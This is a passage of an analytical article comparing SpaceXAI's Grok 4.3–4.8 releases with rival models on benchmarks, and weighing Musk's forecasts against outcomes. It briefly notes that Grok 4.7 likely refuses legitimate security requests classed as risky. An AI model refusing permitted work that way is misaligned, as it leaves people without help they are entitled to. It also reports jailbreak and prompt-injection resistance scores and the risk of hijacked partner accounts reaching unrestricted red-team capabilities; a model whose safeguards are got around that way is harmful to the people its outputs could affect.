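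F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* provides some direct evidence about Grok 4.7. In late November it ranked the model third for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with a score of 93.31. F5 sells security products, but it has no obvious reason to favour Grok. Fable 5.1 scored a point lower, at 92.30, although FAR.AI had found Fable 5.1's predecessor far harder to break than Grok 4.5. Either Grok has nearly caught up, or common attacks no longer separate the leading models. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because the models in third to ninth place are within 1.6 points of one another. FAR.AI plans to test new models as they appear, and a result for Grok 4.7 would be better evidence than F5's.

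SpaceXAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and says they confirmed its findings about the model's cyber capabilities. It did not identify the evaluators, so readers can't judge their independence or tell whether any worked for a government institute.

### Invite-only access for security partners

Security professionals often need help that safeguards are designed to refuse. For example, a red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and many of its requests look just like a criminal's. SpaceXAI has started giving selected cybersecurity partners invitation-only access to Grok 4.7's red-team capabilities for defensive research. The framework permits this by letting the company reserve a model's full abilities for trusted partners and government agencies.

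The arrangement makes sense because it relies on who is asking, which can't be determined by filtering the request alone. SpaceXAI can then be strict with the public without obstructing its partners. But partner accounts become valuable targets, because a thief who took one over could also get the unrestricted abilities. In its announcement, SpaceXAI does not name the partners or explain how it chooses and monitors them.

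Independent researchers and small security firms without an invitation still face the ordinary safeguards. If one of them makes a legitimate request that SpaceXAI classes as risky, Grok 4.7 will probably refuse it, and that refusal would count as a success on HackerBench.

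## Whether frequent releases are closing the gap

By the best general measure, SpaceXAI narrowed the gap with its rivals considerably between April and August 2026. Its rivals pulled ahead again in the autumn, and almost ten weeks after releasing Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI had still not made a successor generally available.

### Four models in five months

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, launched Grok 4.3 on 30 April. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, 69 days later. Grok 4.6 came out 35 days after that, on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 came out after another 40 days, on 21 September.

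Musk publicly predicted much of this. tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* records his predictions of 28 July, and Axios records those he made in mid-August. *Grok 4.7 Is Coming Soon* (Maren, 2026) covers the ten-day countdown he began on 2 September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his September comments on Grok 4.7 and 4.8 in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
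|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Grok 4.6 around 7 August | Five days late |
| 28 July | Grok 4.7 "a few weeks" after Grok 4.6 | Nearly six weeks after |
| Mid-August | Grok 4.7 in three to four weeks | About 12 days past the later date |
| Mid-August | Grok 4.7 will beat all current models | Behind Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on CursorBench 4.0 |
| 2 September | Grok 4.7 in ten days | Nine days late |
| 14 September | Grok 4.7 roughly equal to Opus 5 | 0.3 points behind it on CursorBench 4.0 |
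| Mid-September | Grok 4.8 finishes training that week | Still in training on 10 November |

Musk's predicted release dates were off by only days, but his forecasts of quality were less reliable. A month before Grok 4.7's release, he expected it to surpass every model then on sale. A week before, he expected it only to match one of them. The second forecast was about right for Cursor's test but too optimistic for Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 is well behind Opus 5. He presumably knew much more about the nearly finished model in September than he had in August, so his forecasts for models still months away deserve considerable skepticism.

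### How SpaceXAI kept the intervals short

Grok 4.6 could follow Grok 4.5 so quickly because it was a fine-tuned version of that model, not a new one. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 the same 1.5 trillion parameters as Grok 4.6, although tbreak describes Grok 4.6's size as a big step up.

SpaceXAI says it gave Grok 4.6 a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5 had, with more engineering data and a better optimiser, the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters. Grok 4.5 wrote the worked examples for Grok 4.6, which must have been far quicker than hiring people to write them.

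Grok 4.7 has a new base model, yet the wait for it was only five days longer than for Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI worked on the two at the same time. According to Maren, Musk said Grok 4.7's initial training was complete by 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 came out. Grok 4.7 therefore took much longer to make than the 40 days between the two releases. Grok 4.8 was also well into training before customers had Grok 4.7.

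Training one base model while refining another takes a lot of hardware. tbreak puts the number of GPUs in SpaceXAI's Colossus data centres in Memphis at more than 500,000, enough to do both.

Frequent releases don't necessarily mean fast improvement. The largest gain in the series, from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, came after the longest interval between releases and with a base model three times the size of the previous one.

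### The Intelligence Index, one version at a time

Artificial Analysis has changed its Intelligence Index several times this year, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. On the July version, Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Grok 4.3 scored 38, a gain of 16 points. Grok 4.3 had scored 53 in April, before the index became harder in June. Grok 4.6's 61 in August and Grok 4.7's more recent 35 also come from different versions, so the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse.

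Scores also shifted a little within one version. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from around the start of August, lists Claude Opus 5 at 61 points, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On 12 August Artificial Analysis scored each model two points higher. The gaps between the models stayed the same, so the table below shows gaps, and each row uses scores from a single version.

| Version | Newest Grok | Leading rival | Gap |
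|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, April | Grok 4.3: 53 | Claude Opus 4.7: 57 | 4 |
| 4.1, for July's models | Grok 4.5: 56 | Claude Fable 5: 62 | 6 |
| 4.1, August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |
| 4.3, early September | Grok 4.6: probably 42 to 47 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | 6 or more |

The April row understates how far Grok was behind. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) also compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already out. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on version 4.1, and Opus 4.8 scored 56 in July. On that version, Grok 4.3 was about 17 points behind GPT-5.5.

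On version 4.1, Grok's gap to the best model available at each launch fell from about 17 points to 6 and then to 2. This narrowing is the best evidence that SpaceXAI was catching up, and it is well outside the margin of error, which Artificial Analysis (2026) puts at about one point either way for a single score. By the same margin, Grok 4.6 was level with Sol and indistinguishable from Fable 5, and its two-point gap to Opus 5 was only just large enough to be a real difference.

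The index then changed again. If the September range for Grok 4.6 is right, the model went from two points behind Opus 5 to at least four behind, although neither model had changed since August. The range is an inference, because Artificial Analysis gave no overall score for Grok 4.6 when it announced version 4.3 of the index. The announcement lists the leaders down to Sol at 47 and doesn't include Grok, so Grok 4.6 probably scored below 47. It probably also scored at least 42, because SpaceXAI had ranked above Moonshot a few days earlier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored at least 42 on version 4.3.

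A change of one test in the index could explain most of that. The August index included Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%, about the same as the leaders. Version 4.3 of the index replaced it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Artificial Analysis measured 49.0% for Opus 5 and about 18% for Grok 4.6. The test makes up 10% of the index, so the 31-point difference widens the gap between the two models' overall scores by about three points.

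The move from version 4.0 of the index to the harder version 4.1 also widened the gap between Grok and a rival. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led Grok 4.3 by four points on the old version and eight on the new one. The gap in August was probably small partly because the index included easy tests on which every strong model scored about the same. SpaceXAI had still improved a lot, but it was further behind than the two-point gap suggested.

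The current version is harder still. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.6 at 31 on version 5.0.2, against a median of 44 for models in the same broad price class. Grok 4.7's score of 35 is almost certainly from the version 5 series too, since even Grok 4.6 scored in the 40s on version 4.3. If so, Grok 4.7 is about four points above its predecessor and nine below the median.

That median was 41 in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' page for Grok 4.6, so it rose three points in about two weeks. New models are the most likely cause, though Artificial Analysis also moved from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1 in that time. Grok 4.6's score stayed at 31.

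### What the rivals did in the meantime

SpaceXAI's competitors also release models quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes the week in July when Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 all came out. Grok 4.5 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index on 8 July. Nine days later, three of the new models had passed it, leaving it about seventh.

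Rivals' newer models also overtook Grok 4.6. In August, SpaceXAI was tied with OpenAI for second on the index, behind Anthropic. On 2 September, the day Musk started his ten-day countdown, Artificial Analysis published results for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and GPT-6 Astra arrived the next day. By 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among labs and SpaceXAI fourth.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, one day after Grok 4.7 came out, and has since added Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 and then, by mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index on 28 October, and Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. At that point, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Neon third.

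Cursor's CursorBench 4.1 table included most of these models on 1 December. The table below gives each model's result at its best setting.

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.5% | $8.52 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 61.4% | $8.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.5% | $9.14 |
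| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.4% | $8.63 |
| **Grok 4.7** | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.4% | $1.14 |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.3% | $5.26 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 41.9% | $2.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | $7.60 |

Grok 4.7 ranks eighth, 16.8 points behind the leader. Its true rank is probably lower, because Cursor had no results for any GPT-6 model. In September, on version 4.0, it was 5.5 points behind Fable 5.1. The two gaps come from different versions, but Grok's score differs by only 2.3 points between them, so most of the increase must come from better rivals. The gap had already widened on version 4.0, where Opus 5.5 at high effort scored 9.7 points more than Grok's best.

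These results also weaken the argument that Grok is behind but cheaper. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Neon scores 57.7% for $3.07 per task, nine points more than Grok 4.7's best result at less than a third of the cost.

### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

In mid-September, Musk expected Grok 4.8 to be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 to match Astra or Fable, and Grok 5 to perhaps surpass everything then available. Asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a person can), he replied that that would be Grok 5.

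By the end of the month, Musk had seen Anthropic's new model, Opus 5.5. PCWPlus' *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól* summarises an interview with China Media Group in which he called Grok 4.7 a good workhorse but not as good as Opus 5.5. He expected to catch up some time in 2027 and attributed the gap partly to experience, since his company had been developing AI for about three years and Anthropic for about six.

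Musk also sees a possible advantage in the large amounts of real engineering data at Tesla and SpaceX. He thinks a model trained on it could excel at physical and engineering problems, but he said SpaceXAI had used only a small amount of it so far, which makes the idea hard to judge. This also suggests that the SpaceX data he promised in August for Grok 4.7 played a minor part at most.

On 10 November Musk wrote that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He thought Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

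EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports Musk's explanation for the wait. SpaceXAI had replaced JAX, a library for programming neural networks, and SGLang, a program for running finished models efficiently, with its own systems in C and C++, and had heavily revised the worked examples. Musk said that the model's scores were improving during reinforcement learning but that he was not impressed with its current state.

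The rewrite may speed up training later, because reinforcement learning depends on a huge number of attempts and faster software lets the model make them sooner. For now, it has helped to end the run of quick releases. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) relays reports that several variants of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing through Grok Bot, but as of 29 November SpaceXAI had published no price, benchmark results or general release date. By then, 69 days had passed since Grok 4.7's release, as long as the wait between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

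Grok 5 did not appear to have been released by 1 December. On that date, Artificial Analysis still recommended Grok 4.7 to users of Grok 4.6 as the newer model, and Cursor's table listed no later Grok model.

### Catching up, or following at a distance

The Intelligence Index up to August and a related ranking for agents support the view that SpaceXAI is catching up. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that both models scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, ahead of Fable 5 and Sol. This tie is the closest Grok has come this year to outright first place on a broad outside benchmark.

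The tie did not last, partly because the tests changed. Less than three weeks after Musk celebrated it, Artificial Analysis replaced two of the three agent tests in its Intelligence Index. Grok 4.6 was still close to the top on the new office automation test but far below it on the new Terminal-Bench. So its strength in office automation was real, but it had appeared equal in terminal work only because the old test had become too easy.

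The gap looks steadier when measured by how long SpaceXAI takes to match a particular rival model. Artificial Analysis had reported results for Fable 5 by 9 June, and Grok 4.6 matched that model on the Intelligence Index about nine weeks later. Opus 5 appeared between 17 July and 12 August, and Grok 4.7 nearly matched it on CursorBench 4.0 six to nine weeks after that. These figures are rough and come from two different tests, but both put SpaceXAI about two months behind Anthropic, which had advanced further by the time SpaceXAI caught up with each model.

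The delay is already longer for Opus 5.5. Ten weeks after its release, no available Grok model had matched it, and Musk had ruled out Grok 4.8 as it stood in November. If Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 on Musk's schedule, in January or February 2027, the delay will be 16 to 20 weeks, about twice as long as before.

The gap between SpaceXAI and its rivals appears at best to have stayed the same since September, and it may well be growing. Grok 4.7 is better than Grok 4.6 and has some strong results in law and hardware design, but rivals released better models more often during the same ten weeks.

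Even if Musk's forecast for Grok 5 comes true, the model would not put SpaceXAI ahead of Anthropic. Fable 5.2 already scores three points higher than Opus 5.5 on CursorBench 4.1, and Anthropic will probably have a newer model by February. In July, Musk called Anthropic the leader and wrote on X that it would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon".
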